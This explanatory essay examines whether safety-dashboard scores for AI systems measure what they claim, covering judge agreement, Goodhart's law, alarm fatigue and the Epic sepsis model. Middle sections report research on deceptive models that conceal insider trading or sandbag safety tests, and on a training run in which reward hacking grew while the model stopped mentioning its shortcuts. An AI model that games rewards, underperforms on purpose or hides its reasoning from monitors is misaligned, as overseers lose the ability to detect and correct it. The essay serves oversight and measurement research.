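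Many developers skip the definition. According to Wallach and colleagues, the developers of two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping in language models started with a broad description and left crowdworkers to decide whether, for example, a factually true generalisation counts as a stereotype. Writing a usable definition is also hard. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), an expert reviewed three structured definitions of hate-based rhetoric, one written by a language model, one by a group of AI agents, and one that the researchers adapted from published work. The expert gave all three the lowest mark for clarity, 1 out of 5. This is one expert's opinion, and the expert was also a co-author, but it suggests that a published definition does not settle what a judge should look for.

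Practical pressures can also shape the definition. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare, who mostly started from the data they had. They weighed validity against cost, simplicity and ease of prediction, and sometimes replaced one prediction target with another. The study did not cover safety dashboards, but a vendor that already owns a good profanity filter has a similar incentive to build a "harmful content" tile around it. Dell and Rambachan note that AI now makes it easy to draft many plausible rubrics for one concept. A vendor could therefore try twenty definitions of harm and keep the one with the lowest defect rate, unless it had to justify the choice in advance.

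Jacobs and Wallach use the gap between a concept and the instrument used to measure it to explain a dispute about the fairness of COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists showed that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that Black and white defendants rated high risk reoffended at the same rate. Researchers then proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, a tool like COMPAS cannot be fair in both senses. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides were arguing about what fairness means, although their argument looked mathematical.

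The same conflict would arise with a tile labelled "fairness". Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 5% of harmless ones, for both English-speaking and Spanish-speaking customers. If 2% of the English replies and 10% of the Spanish replies are harmful, about 27% of the English alerts and 67% of the Spanish alerts will be correct. The designer cannot determine by collecting more data whether fairness should mean equal error rates, which this judge has, or equally trustworthy alerts, which it does not.

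### From one reply to a decision

An operator who acts on the 2% relies on more than the judge's accuracy. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) describes validation as stating the claims behind an interpretation or use of a score, then evaluating them. The claims form a chain of four inferences, which could look like this for the tile.

| Inference | Claim about the tile | Evidence it needs |
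|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The judge's score for a reply follows the written definition of harm | Expert ratings of the same replies, and correlations with rudeness and other rival constructs |
| Generalization | The rate among graded replies is close to the rate the judge would find in all replies | Random sampling, a large enough sample, and repeated grading of the same replies |
| Extrapolation | The replies that count as defects are the ones likely to hurt customers in real use | Complaints, incident reports, and expert review of what happened after the reply |
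| Decision | Operators should investigate when the rate exceeds 3% | The costs of missed failures and false alarms, and a comparison of decisions with and without the tile |

Strong evidence for one inference cannot make up for a gap in another. Suppose the judge is very accurate, but the 2% comes from 10 defects in a random sample of 500 replies. The 95% confidence interval for the whole day's rate runs from about 1% to 3.6%, so the operator cannot tell whether the rate exceeded the 3% limit. A larger sample would make the generalization to the whole day sound, but the extrapolation from scores to harm could still fail, because a graphic reply to a crime novelist may score 6 and hurt nobody, while a calm reply that gives the wrong dose of a medicine may score 0 and put someone in hospital.

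Published evidence tends to be scarcer for the later links in the chain. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) reviewed 791 measures of AI ethics principles from 257 papers. They found little documentation of how the measures relate to harm that users experience, or of what score should lead to a change in design or deployment. Nearly half of the measures concerned fairness, and the main search ended in August 2023, so the review is only indirect evidence about the harmful-content tiles on today's dashboards.

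The chain also shows what to recheck after a change. A new judge model requires new evidence about scoring. If the retailer starts serving teenagers, it needs new evidence about extrapolation and perhaps a new definition of harm, even if the software stays the same.

### Do the consequences count?

Researchers disagree about whether evidence on decisions and their effects is part of validity. Samuel Messick, a psychologist who studied educational testing, argued that the consequences of using a score are fundamental to its validity. Jacobs and Wallach agree, partly because measures shape how people understand the thing measured. For example, an operator who sees the harmful content tile every day may come to think of harm as whatever the tile counts. *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity* notes that the 2014 professional testing standards of three American associations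 also give central importance to both the interpretation and the use of scores.

Cizek takes the opposite view in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, arguing that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for how people use it, and that each needs its own methods. For example, an accurate thermometer stays accurate even if a hospital adopts a foolish rule for acting on fevers.

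In an example from Wallach and colleagues, a company measures demeaning text to suppress it, and its system may also block replies that members of the affected groups want, such as advice on writing about their own experiences. Both Messick's and Cizek's views give the company a reason to act, but for Messick this result would bear on the score's validity, while for Cizek the score could still be valid and the company would have to defend or change its policy of suppression.

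This dispute affects what a dashboard vendor may mean by "validated" and who has to supply the evidence. If consequences are part of validity, a vendor cannot call a tile validated until someone has studied the operators who use it and the people their decisions affect. If they aren't, the vendor only needs evidence that the score means what its label says, and the company that installs the dashboard has to make a separate case for relying on it. The narrower usage makes faults easier to locate, because an engineer who learns that a score is "not valid" knows to check the judge or the definition rather than the operator's instructions. But buyers may read "validated" as "proven to improve oversight", and then nobody may study the dashboard's effects in use.

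The two sides disagree less when using a score changes what it measures. Jacobs and Wallach report that after school districts tied resources and jobs to teacher ratings, teachers taught to the test and schools manipulated their scores. Developers could similarly adjust a chatbot until the judge's harmful content rate falls from 4% to 1%, while expert reviewers still find harm in 4% of replies. Cronbach and Meehl likewise wrote that a test has poor validity if coaching raises pupils' scores without improving their schoolwork. The tile's label could therefore be accurate at launch and wrong a year later because the developers had used the tile as a target.

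## How well do the scores in use hold up when checked?

In its transparency note, Microsoft describes how it checked the model judge behind Foundry's harmful content scores. For each kind of harm, human labellers and the judge scored the same 500 English texts, each a single exchange, on the scale from 0 to 7. Microsoft then counted how often the two scores were identical, within one level of each other, and within two. It reports high match rates for sexual and self-harm content and lower rates for violence and for hateful and unfair content, but gives no percentages.

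A tolerance of two levels is generous. Two raters who each pick one of the eight levels at random can produce 64 pairs of scores. The scores are identical in 8 of these pairs, differ by one level in 14 and differ by two in 12, so the raters would match within two levels 53% of the time (34 of 64). Chance matches are even more common if most of the texts are harmless. The last column of the table below assumes that each rater gives a 0 to a random 90% of the texts and spreads the rest evenly over levels 1 to 7.

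| Tolerance | Chance matches, all levels equally likely | Chance matches, 90% of scores are 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 12.5% | 81% |
| Within one level | 34% | 84% |
| Within two levels | 53% | 87% |

A judge that gave every text a 0 would match the second kind of rater within two levels 93% of the time, even though it would never report a defect. Microsoft warns that easy samples raise the match rate, but it does not say what share of the texts in its own test were harmless.

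Two scores can also fall on opposite sides of the threshold even when they match within the tolerance. In the earlier example of 1,000 graded replies, 15 belonged at severity 4–5 and 5 at 6–7, so the defect rate was 2%. A judge that scored every reply two levels too low would match the correct scores within two levels every time. But the 15 replies at 4–5 would pass, and the tile would show a defect rate of 0.5%.

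The people and the judge followed different guidelines. The judge's began as a copy of the human ones, but the two sets have since diverged, most of all for hateful and unfair content. Microsoft attributes the lower match rates partly to this divergence and partly to longer, more complex guidelines. A low match rate could therefore mean either that the judge misapplied a definition or that it correctly applied a different one.

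The two harms with the best match rates, sexual and self-harm content, are among those whose definitions Microsoft calls preliminary. People and software may agree more often when a definition is simple, even if it leaves out much of the harm. The hate metric covers some groups defined by gender, race, ethnicity or nationality, but it does not yet cover disability, sexuality or religion. If the retailer's chatbot mocked a customer's religion, the tile might stay green, and a high match rate on other texts would not reveal the gap.

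Microsoft deserves credit for disclosing all this. Customers can learn from the note that the findings may not hold for other languages or for long conversations. Foundry also lets reviewers mark individual scores as right or wrong, so the retailer could collect evidence of their accuracy on its own traffic.

### Agreement beyond chance

Statisticians correct for lucky matches by subtracting them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two raters, is:

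(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The same formula works when scores within a set tolerance of each other count as matches. If a vendor reported a match rate of 90%, kappa would be 0.79 if chance alone would produce matches 53% of the time, but only 0.23 if chance would produce them 87% of the time.

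*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveys 55 papers related to the evaluation of AI agents and finds that 26 report no measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. Five of the 55 contain no ratings to compare. Caban picked papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the proportion does not describe the whole field.

Gurram's study of automated graders for agents that use software tools is one of the surveyed papers that does make the correction. Caban reports that the study's two human annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.835. A single model judge, GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.567 against the humans, and a panel of three models reached only 0.432. A grader that searched for matching text scored 0.049, barely above chance. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so current judges may do much better, but the panel's lower score suggests that adding judges does not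 automatically improve accuracy.

Krippendorff's alpha is another chance-corrected measure of agreement, and it also works for more than two raters. Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may deploy a system. These minimums are conventions rather than derived limits.

Caban's survey also tested model judges, because three language models classified the same 55 papers independently of the author. The four raters had an alpha of 0.83 on which measure of agreement a paper reported, but only 0.54 on whether that measure suited the paper's design. The first answer is printed in the paper, while the second requires interpretation, as does judging whether a reply is harmful. The models also had to quote the sentence behind each classification, and 8–10% of their quotations did not appear in the paper. Foundry's judge gives a written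 reason with each score, and an operator investigating an alert would be wise to compare that reason with the reply.

Even a high kappa is only as informative as the human ratings behind it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* describes how researchers validated model judges on SummEval, a collection of text summaries with human ratings. The human raters received a definition of fluency, a scale from 1 to 5 and several summaries to compare. Researchers who later tested judges on these summaries changed or omitted the definition, used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and often had the judge rate one summary at a time. A judge's correlation with the human scores is therefore weak evidence that both were rating fluency. The paper also cites evidence that judges apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions, and that they mix up separate criteria, as judge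 B did with harmfulness and rudeness.

On some aspects of safety, experts do not agree closely enough for their ratings to serve as a standard. Caban cites a study by Jafari and colleagues in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of a language model's replies about mental health. Their alpha was −0.2, meaning they agreed less than chance would predict, so no judge could agree closely with all three. Microsoft's high match rate for self-harm content is consistent with this, because its labellers rated the severity of content by written guidelines, which is easier than deciding whether a reply is safe for a particular patient. To validate a judge for a tile labelled "safe mental health advice", a vendor would first have to settle what the psychiatrists disagreed about.

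Agreement among AI judges is a poor substitute for agreement with people. Faisal and colleagues had language models rate toxic text in 60 language varieties, and the models agreed with one another more than with people. A dashboard that ran three judges and showed their agreement as "confidence" could display a high figure for scores that most readers would reject.

### Do errors multiply?

A judge is often only one source of error in a safety score. Before release, a language model may write the test tasks and another may play the user, so the judge grades the system's behaviour in an artificial conversation. Caban gives each of these three stages a validity between 0 and 1 and proposes that the validity of the final score cannot exceed their product:

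V(total) ≤ V(tasks) × V(simulated users) × V(judge)

If three successive stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, at most 42% remains. Errors in the early stages can be large. In one benchmark of customer service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. In another study, agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model simulated the customer.

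Caban presents the formula as a conceptual model, not a theorem, and it assumes that the stages fail independently. Suppose the three stages spoil 30, 20 and 25 of 100 test cases. If they fail independently, 42 cases remain intact. If they all tend to spoil the same difficult cases, as many as 70 can remain, and if each stage spoils different cases, only 25 do. The product is therefore not a true upper limit when errors overlap, and the only guaranteed limit in this simplified picture is the validity of the weakest stage.

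Caban is concerned with another kind of dependence, which arises when models from one provider write the tasks, play the user and grade the results. These models may share biases, such as favoring long answers. Validity estimates taken from other systems would miss these biases and so be too high. Foundry's pre-release evaluations carry some of this risk because Microsoft uses one GPT-4o model to generate hostile prompts and another to grade the replies. Shared weaknesses can therefore make the formula overstate how many cases are spoiled, while also making its inputs too optimistic. Readers can't tell from three separate percentages which effect is larger.

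The inputs are also different kinds of quantity. The task figure describes how closely the tasks resemble an ideal set, while the judge figure measures agreement, so a kappa of 0.57 does not mean that 57% of the signal survives. Caban applied the model to five configurations of well-known agent benchmarks and could not compute a total for any of them, because none had a suitable figure for the judging stage. Most used fixed rules instead of a judge, so there was no agreement between raters to measure. Fixed rules can still be wrong. For example, a rule that looks for the word "Paris" will accept the answer "Paris is not the capital".

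On a dashboard for live traffic, real customers replace the invented tasks and simulated users, so only the judging stage applies directly. Caban's idea still applies to a tile that shows pre-release scores. It is also a good reason to test each stage separately, as Kane's chain of inferences requires, but the product depends too much on its assumptions to display.

### Probes of a model's internal activity

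Some monitoring scores come from probes rather than from a judge that reads text. A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Probes take little compute to run because the model has already computed the activations, and they might detect problems that are not visible in the output. They are the first layer of OpenAI's process for detecting misaligned behaviour.

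In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers from Llama 3.3 70B. They then tested the probes in more realistic scenarios, including one in which the model concealed insider trading and another in which it deliberately did badly on a safety test. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat replies raised an alert, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies. The researchers still judged the probes' performance insufficient as a robust defence against deception.

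The study tested the probes on scenarios that differed from their training examples, so it is better evidence that they detect deception than a test on those examples would be. But the 1% false alarm rate was measured on chat unrelated to deception, and a probe that merely responded to the topic of deception would also do well on that test. A bank would need to know how often the probe raised an alert when the bank's chatbot honestly explained how a common fraud works.

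Results for one probe also transfer poorly to others. A probe reads the activations of one particular model, so a company that replaces the model must train and check a new probe, even if the dashboard tile keeps the same name. A judge that reads only text can at least stay the same when the system it monitors changes.

### The Epic sepsis score

In a well-documented older case, hospitals widely adopted a risk score before outsiders had properly checked it. The score is for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save patients who have it. Epic, a large American vendor of health record software, offers a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from the record every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model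 in Hospitalized Patients*.

The study compared the scores with later diagnoses for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. The table shows the results when a score of 6 or more counts as an alert.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The score missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. An alert is most useful when a patient has sepsis and staff have not given antibiotics in time, but the score identified just 183 such patients.

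Wong and colleagues also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic's documents reported values of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan study found 0.63.

Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and ignored the analysis and tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. The objection is fair for the table, because a different threshold would have changed the number of alerts and missed cases. It is weaker for the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. Retraining the model on local data could have raised the AUC, but in that case the vendor's published figures were not a good guide for a hospital that installed the model as delivered. The study covered only one health system, so results at other hospitals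 might have been better or worse.

In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model. The company now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before use. It had also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on whether doctors had ordered antibiotics.

The last change addressed construct validity. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a score that rises after the order may measure the doctor's suspicion rather than the patient's risk. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, before the overhaul. The original model had an AUC of 0.62 when they counted all scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis.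 When they left out scores from after treatment had begun, it performed at about chance, so its apparent accuracy had come partly from information the staff already had.

A trial at another hospital suggests that the score could still be useful. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients in Cleveland to standard care or to care in which the score triggered an alert to the doctors and the department's pharmacists. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. The trial cannot separate the effect of the score from that of involving a pharmacist, but it shows that a low AUC at one hospital doesn't settle whether an alert will help at another with different patients and a different response to the alert.

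For AI dashboards, the Epic case is mainly a warning about vendors' own figures. The retailer would have more trouble checking its scores than the hospital did. Doctors eventually find out whether most patients had sepsis, so researchers could compare 38,455 scores with outcomes. Most customers who receive a harmful reply never report it, so a "harmful content" score could be as weak as Epic's for years without anyone collecting the evidence.

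### When pressure changes a score's meaning

Like the teacher ratings, a score for an AI system can lose validity under pressure. Google reported a clear example, involving reward hacking, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work on the model, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) gives the details.

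Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often mention shortcuts in it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one language model read another's reasoning during coding tasks. The monitor could detect reward hacking far more effectively this way than by seeing only the model's actions and outputs, even when it was weaker than the model it monitored.

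In the training run that Google analysed, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training. But features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

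The figures are easier to compare if we assume that the run starts with 100 shortcuts and that their number grows by 26%, as the suspicious features did. This is only an approximation, because the features are signs of shortcuts rather than a count of them.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it does not mention | 11 | 46 |
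| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

A dashboard tile that counted hacking-related words would have shown a 61% improvement, and one that counted openly mentioned shortcuts would have shown an improvement of about 10%. But the problem was getting worse, because total shortcuts rose and hidden ones roughly quadrupled. An operator who watched only the model's reasoning would have concluded that training was fixing the problem.

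In a comparable Google run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which in one common version holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. At the start of the run, mentions of shortcuts tracked actual shortcuts fairly well, because the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of them. The penalty applied to mentions, so the model could avoid it by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. In this run, it wrote about them less. This could happen without anyone intending it or knowing that a dashboard tile would later depend on the reasoning.

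Penalizing only a model's answers may not fully protect its reasoning. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (CoT stands for "chain of thought") explains one way the pressure could spread. A model bases its answer on the reasoning before it, so innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking answer more likely. Training that rewards such answers can then also reinforce the reasoning that preceded them. The researchers studied this in a small model that solved puzzles and lost reward each time it used a particular word in its output, a much simpler setting than a commercial system.

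A company can guard against the problem by comparing the tile with something that its training does not reward or penalise. In Google's run, the features of the solutions served that purpose. The retailer could use a monthly expert review of randomly chosen replies, provided the results never enter the developers' training data. However, the company must then leave useful data out of training.

### What practitioners told NIST

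People who monitor AI systems for a living know about these problems. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops named Goodhart's law as a major challenge, along with the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to get rather than where the answer is likely to be. Using a profanity filter to produce the score on a "harmful content" tile would be an example of the streetlight effect. The workshops, held in April and May 2025, included one with 33 participants from federal agencies, another with 26 invited outside experts and the largest with 157 people. NIST worked from notes and did not count how many participants held each view, so the results show which problems practitioners see but not how common they are.

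Participants said that monitoring lacked standards and that it was often unclear what to monitor and how. One asked whether commercial monitoring tools were available and whether anyone had assessed them. Others said that teams need an agreed baseline, and a threshold for how far results may drift from it before someone acts. Without shared standards, a company that buys a dashboard has little to compare the vendor's claims with. Rao and colleagues also note that fields outside AI may already have relevant methods that practitioners have overlooked.

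A shortage of trustworthy labels makes independent checks difficult. Participants reported a lack of high-quality "ground truth" data, or cases where the right answer is known. According to research that Rao and colleagues reviewed, such labels often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available after a system's release. The psychiatrists' ratings suggest that paying for more expert labels doesn't help much if the experts disagree about what they are labelling.

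One participant said that measuring and recording the uncertainty of monitoring results was extremely important but "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". The invented table of 1,000 chatbot answers shows how much this can matter.

 The tile there shows 6.7%. An analyst who knows the judge's sensitivity (90%) and false alarm rate (5%) can work back to the true rate:

(6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%

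The calculation needs an accurate false alarm rate, which someone has to estimate from labelled examples. With 500 harmless texts, an estimate of 5% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. If the real false alarm rate is 3%, the true failure rate is about 4%. If it is 7%, the true failure rate could be zero, because false alarms alone could account for every alert. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point would take about 1,800 harmless texts. An operator who sees only "6.7%" can't tell how many texts were labelled, if any.

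## How many alerts are real, and what do operators do when most are not?

In the earlier example of 1,000 chatbot answers, one answer in fifty was a real failure, and about 27% of alerts were correct. The most serious failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's records, should be much rarer than that. Precision falls as failures become rarer, even if the monitor works exactly as well as before. Bayes' rule gives the relationship:

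precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all cases that are real failures and trigger an alert, and the denominator is the share of all cases that trigger an alert.

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions in a month, and 10 of them contain a real failure. The monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, so it catches 9 of the 10. The tenth raises no alert, so checking the alerts more carefully would not reveal it. The monitor also flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless sessions, or about 1,000. The operator therefore receives about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 are real, a precision of 0.9%. At five minutes per alert, checking them all takes about 84 hours, or more than nine hours for each failure found.

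The vendor of this monitor could truthfully advertise a precision of 99%. The monitor flags 90% of failures and 1% of other sessions, so if half the sessions in the vendor's test set are failures, 90 of every 91 alerts are correct. To predict precision in live use, a buyer needs the sensitivity, the false alarm rate and an estimate of how common failures are in its own traffic.

Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would leave about 100 false alerts. Precision would rise only to 8.3% (9 of 109), though checking would take nine hours instead of 84. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alert in every 11,000 harmless sessions. By the rule of three, developers would need more than 30,000 harmless test sessions without a false alert to show that a monitor is that good. Higher sensitivity would hardly help, since the original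 monitor's precision would be only 1% even if it caught all ten failures.

### What fewer alerts cost

Developers can reduce false alerts by building a monitor that better separates failures from harmless sessions, or by raising the threshold on the one they have. Raising the threshold is quick, but it makes the monitor miss more real failures. The table compares the two options for the same 100,000 sessions. The figures are based on the assumption that the scores of failures and of harmless sessions follow bell curves with the same spread. The last row gives averages over many months.

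| | False alarm rate | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 1% | 9 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Better monitor | 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 100 | 8.3% |
| Original monitor, higher threshold | 0.1% | 7 | 3 | 100 | 6.5% |
| Original monitor, highest threshold | 0.01% | 4.6 | 5.4 | 10 | 31% |

The threshold in the third row produces 900 fewer false alerts than the one in the first row but misses two more failures. That is 450 fewer false alerts, or 37.5 fewer hours of checking, for each additional failure missed. The company should keep the lower threshold if catching one more failure is worth more to it than 37.5 hours of an operator's time.

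In practice, scores for real problems and false alarms can overlap so much that raising the threshold barely improves precision. For example, in *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, van Rossum, Bekhuis and colleagues (2023) tested alarm thresholds on recordings from 46 surgical patients in the Netherlands, who had a total of 15 complications. Their score adds up points for abnormal heart rate, breathing, blood oxygen and temperature. Raising the threshold from 3 points to 5 cut alarms from 2 to 1.2 per patient per day, but the number of complications with an alarm in the preceding 24 hours fell from 12 to 10. The share of alarms that were false fell only from 85% to 83%.

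How often the system updated the score mattered much more. With a threshold of 3, recalculating the score every minute instead of every hour raised alarms to 70 per patient per day. Updating a dashboard in real time may cause a similar increase.

### Alarms in hospitals

These calculations assume that an operator reads the thousandth alert as carefully as the first. Hospitals offer the most evidence on whether people do, because patient monitors produce so many false alarms. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco. About 380,000 of them made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Specialists checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false.

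An alarm can also be correct and still need no response. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed patients' rooms at a children's hospital and classified each alarm. On a general ward, 38.9% of alarms correctly described the patient's state, but only 1.0% needed action. In intensive care, the figures were 75.6% and 12.9%. An AI monitor could have the same problem, for example if it correctly flags violent content in replies to a crime novelist.

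*Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports published estimates that 86% to 99.5% of patient-monitor alarms are false, which corresponds to a precision of 0.5% to 14%. Because these are shares of alarms, the false alarm rate in Bayes' rule could be much lower. Studies that count staff responses are harder to interpret because an emergency that everyone ignored can look like an unimportant alarm. In *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU*, for example, staff acted on 5% of the 600,452 alarms.

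Bonafide and colleagues also found that nurses responded more slowly after many nonactionable alarms. On the ward, nurses took an estimated 7.7 minutes to check on a patient whose monitor had produced fewer than 30 of these alarms in the previous two hours, and 15.6 minutes if it had produced 80 or more. The study included only 36 nurses, too few to adjust for how busy they were or how ill the patients were.

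The effect was much smaller in three Swedish emergency departments. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, report that staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour added one second to the time for the most severe alarms and, by the same analysis, would add about 27 seconds to the time for the others. Staff apparently kept responding quickly to the most severe alarms by letting the others wait longer. Confirming an alarm only means acknowledging it on the monitor, so these times do not show how soon anyone examined the patient.

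Reducing the number of alarms may not restore confidence in them. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, changed the default settings for 17 parameters on the heart monitors in a 20-bed intensive care unit and retrained its nurses. Alarms fell by about a third, from 87.9 to 59.2 per patient per day. But attitudes barely changed among the 24 nurses who completed surveys before and after the project: 21 agreed beforehand that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead staff to turn alarms off inappropriately, and 22 agreed afterwards. Half still wanted more training on the monitors.

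This was a before-and-after comparison in one unit with no control group, and it measured opinions rather than response times. Other projects had better results. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review, describes one that cut nonactionable alarms by 43% without compromising patient safety, and another in which training significantly reduced alarm fatigue. The difference may depend on which alarms a project removes. If a hospital removes real and false alarms in equal proportion, precision stays the same, and a nurse has as much reason as before to doubt the next alarm. Sowan and colleagues did not measure precision, so their result cannot show whether the remaining alarms were more likely to be real.

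### Why people stop responding

A nurse who ignores an alarm may have lost trust in the monitor, may be too busy, or may have correctly judged that the alarm is probably false. Reassurance might restore trust and extra staff would ease the workload, but neither would reduce the share of alarms that are false.

In a 2010 laboratory experiment, reported in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey had 56 people run a simulated chemical plant, where a red light flagged containers that might need repair. Participants could not inspect the containers and had another task to do at the same time. The alarm always had a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%, but the researchers varied how many containers needed repair, so precision (the share of alarms that were real) ranged from about 10% in one group to about 90% in another.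 Participants answered more than 90% of alarms when precision was 70% or higher. Below that, the share they answered was close to the share they believed were real.

Trust was lowest at a precision of 50% and somewhat higher at 10%, even though participants answered the fewest alarms at 10%. This may be because an alarm that is wrong nine times out of ten is predictable. Participants' estimates of precision predicted their responses, and the researchers found no sign that trust explained this relationship. However, they measured trust with a single mark on a scale, which may have missed some aspects of it.

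The participants responded to the odds, but not in the way that would have earned the most points. They gained two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one, so the best strategy was to answer every alarm when precision was above 50% and none when it was below. At 30% precision, someone who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time, while someone who answers a random 30% of alarms, a habit psychologists call probability matching, is right only 58% of the time.

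People ignore far fewer alarms if they can check them. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants, although the first appears to use the same 56 people as the 2010 paper. Participants in the first experiment could not check the alarms, and most left many unanswered when precision was 50% or lower. This effect was dramatically smaller in the second experiment, where participants could look up the data behind each alarm. Making the check more laborious did not change that result, but giving participants another task did. Operators should therefore miss fewer real alerts if a dashboard links each alert to its trace and they have time to open the traces. However, the lowest precision in these experiments was 10%, and nobody knows how many traces an operator would open at a precision of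 0.9%.

Ignoring alerts is not always reasonable, even when only a very small share of them are real. When finding one failure takes more than nine hours of checking, an operator might reasonably skip alerts about rude replies, but not alerts about agents that delete customers' records.

Overload is difficult to isolate outside a laboratory. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared it with desensitization, in which people respond less to an alert as they get used to it. They studied the on-screen reminders shown to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.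 But acceptance did not depend on how many patients a clinician saw, and it did not decline over time for six newly introduced reminders.

These results are evidence against desensitization, at least for those six reminders. But in another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. A rational response would explain the finding about repeats as well as overload would, because a clinician who has already considered a reminder learns little from seeing it again.

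Overload is easily confused with a rational decision to ignore alarms. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator study in which 30 nurses and nursing assistants cared for mannequins while a monitor raised alarms. With default settings, participants answered 68.9% of 18 alarms. With settings tailored to the patient, they answered 86.7% of 11 alarms and reported a lower workload. The researchers attribute the improvement to the smaller number of alarms.

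However, none of the seven alarms that tailoring removed needed action. The remaining eleven included the same eight actionable alarms as before. A participant who always answered those eight and 45% of the rest would have answered 69% of alarms with the default settings and 85% with the tailored ones. The improvement could therefore have occurred without any change in how staff responded to the actionable alarms.

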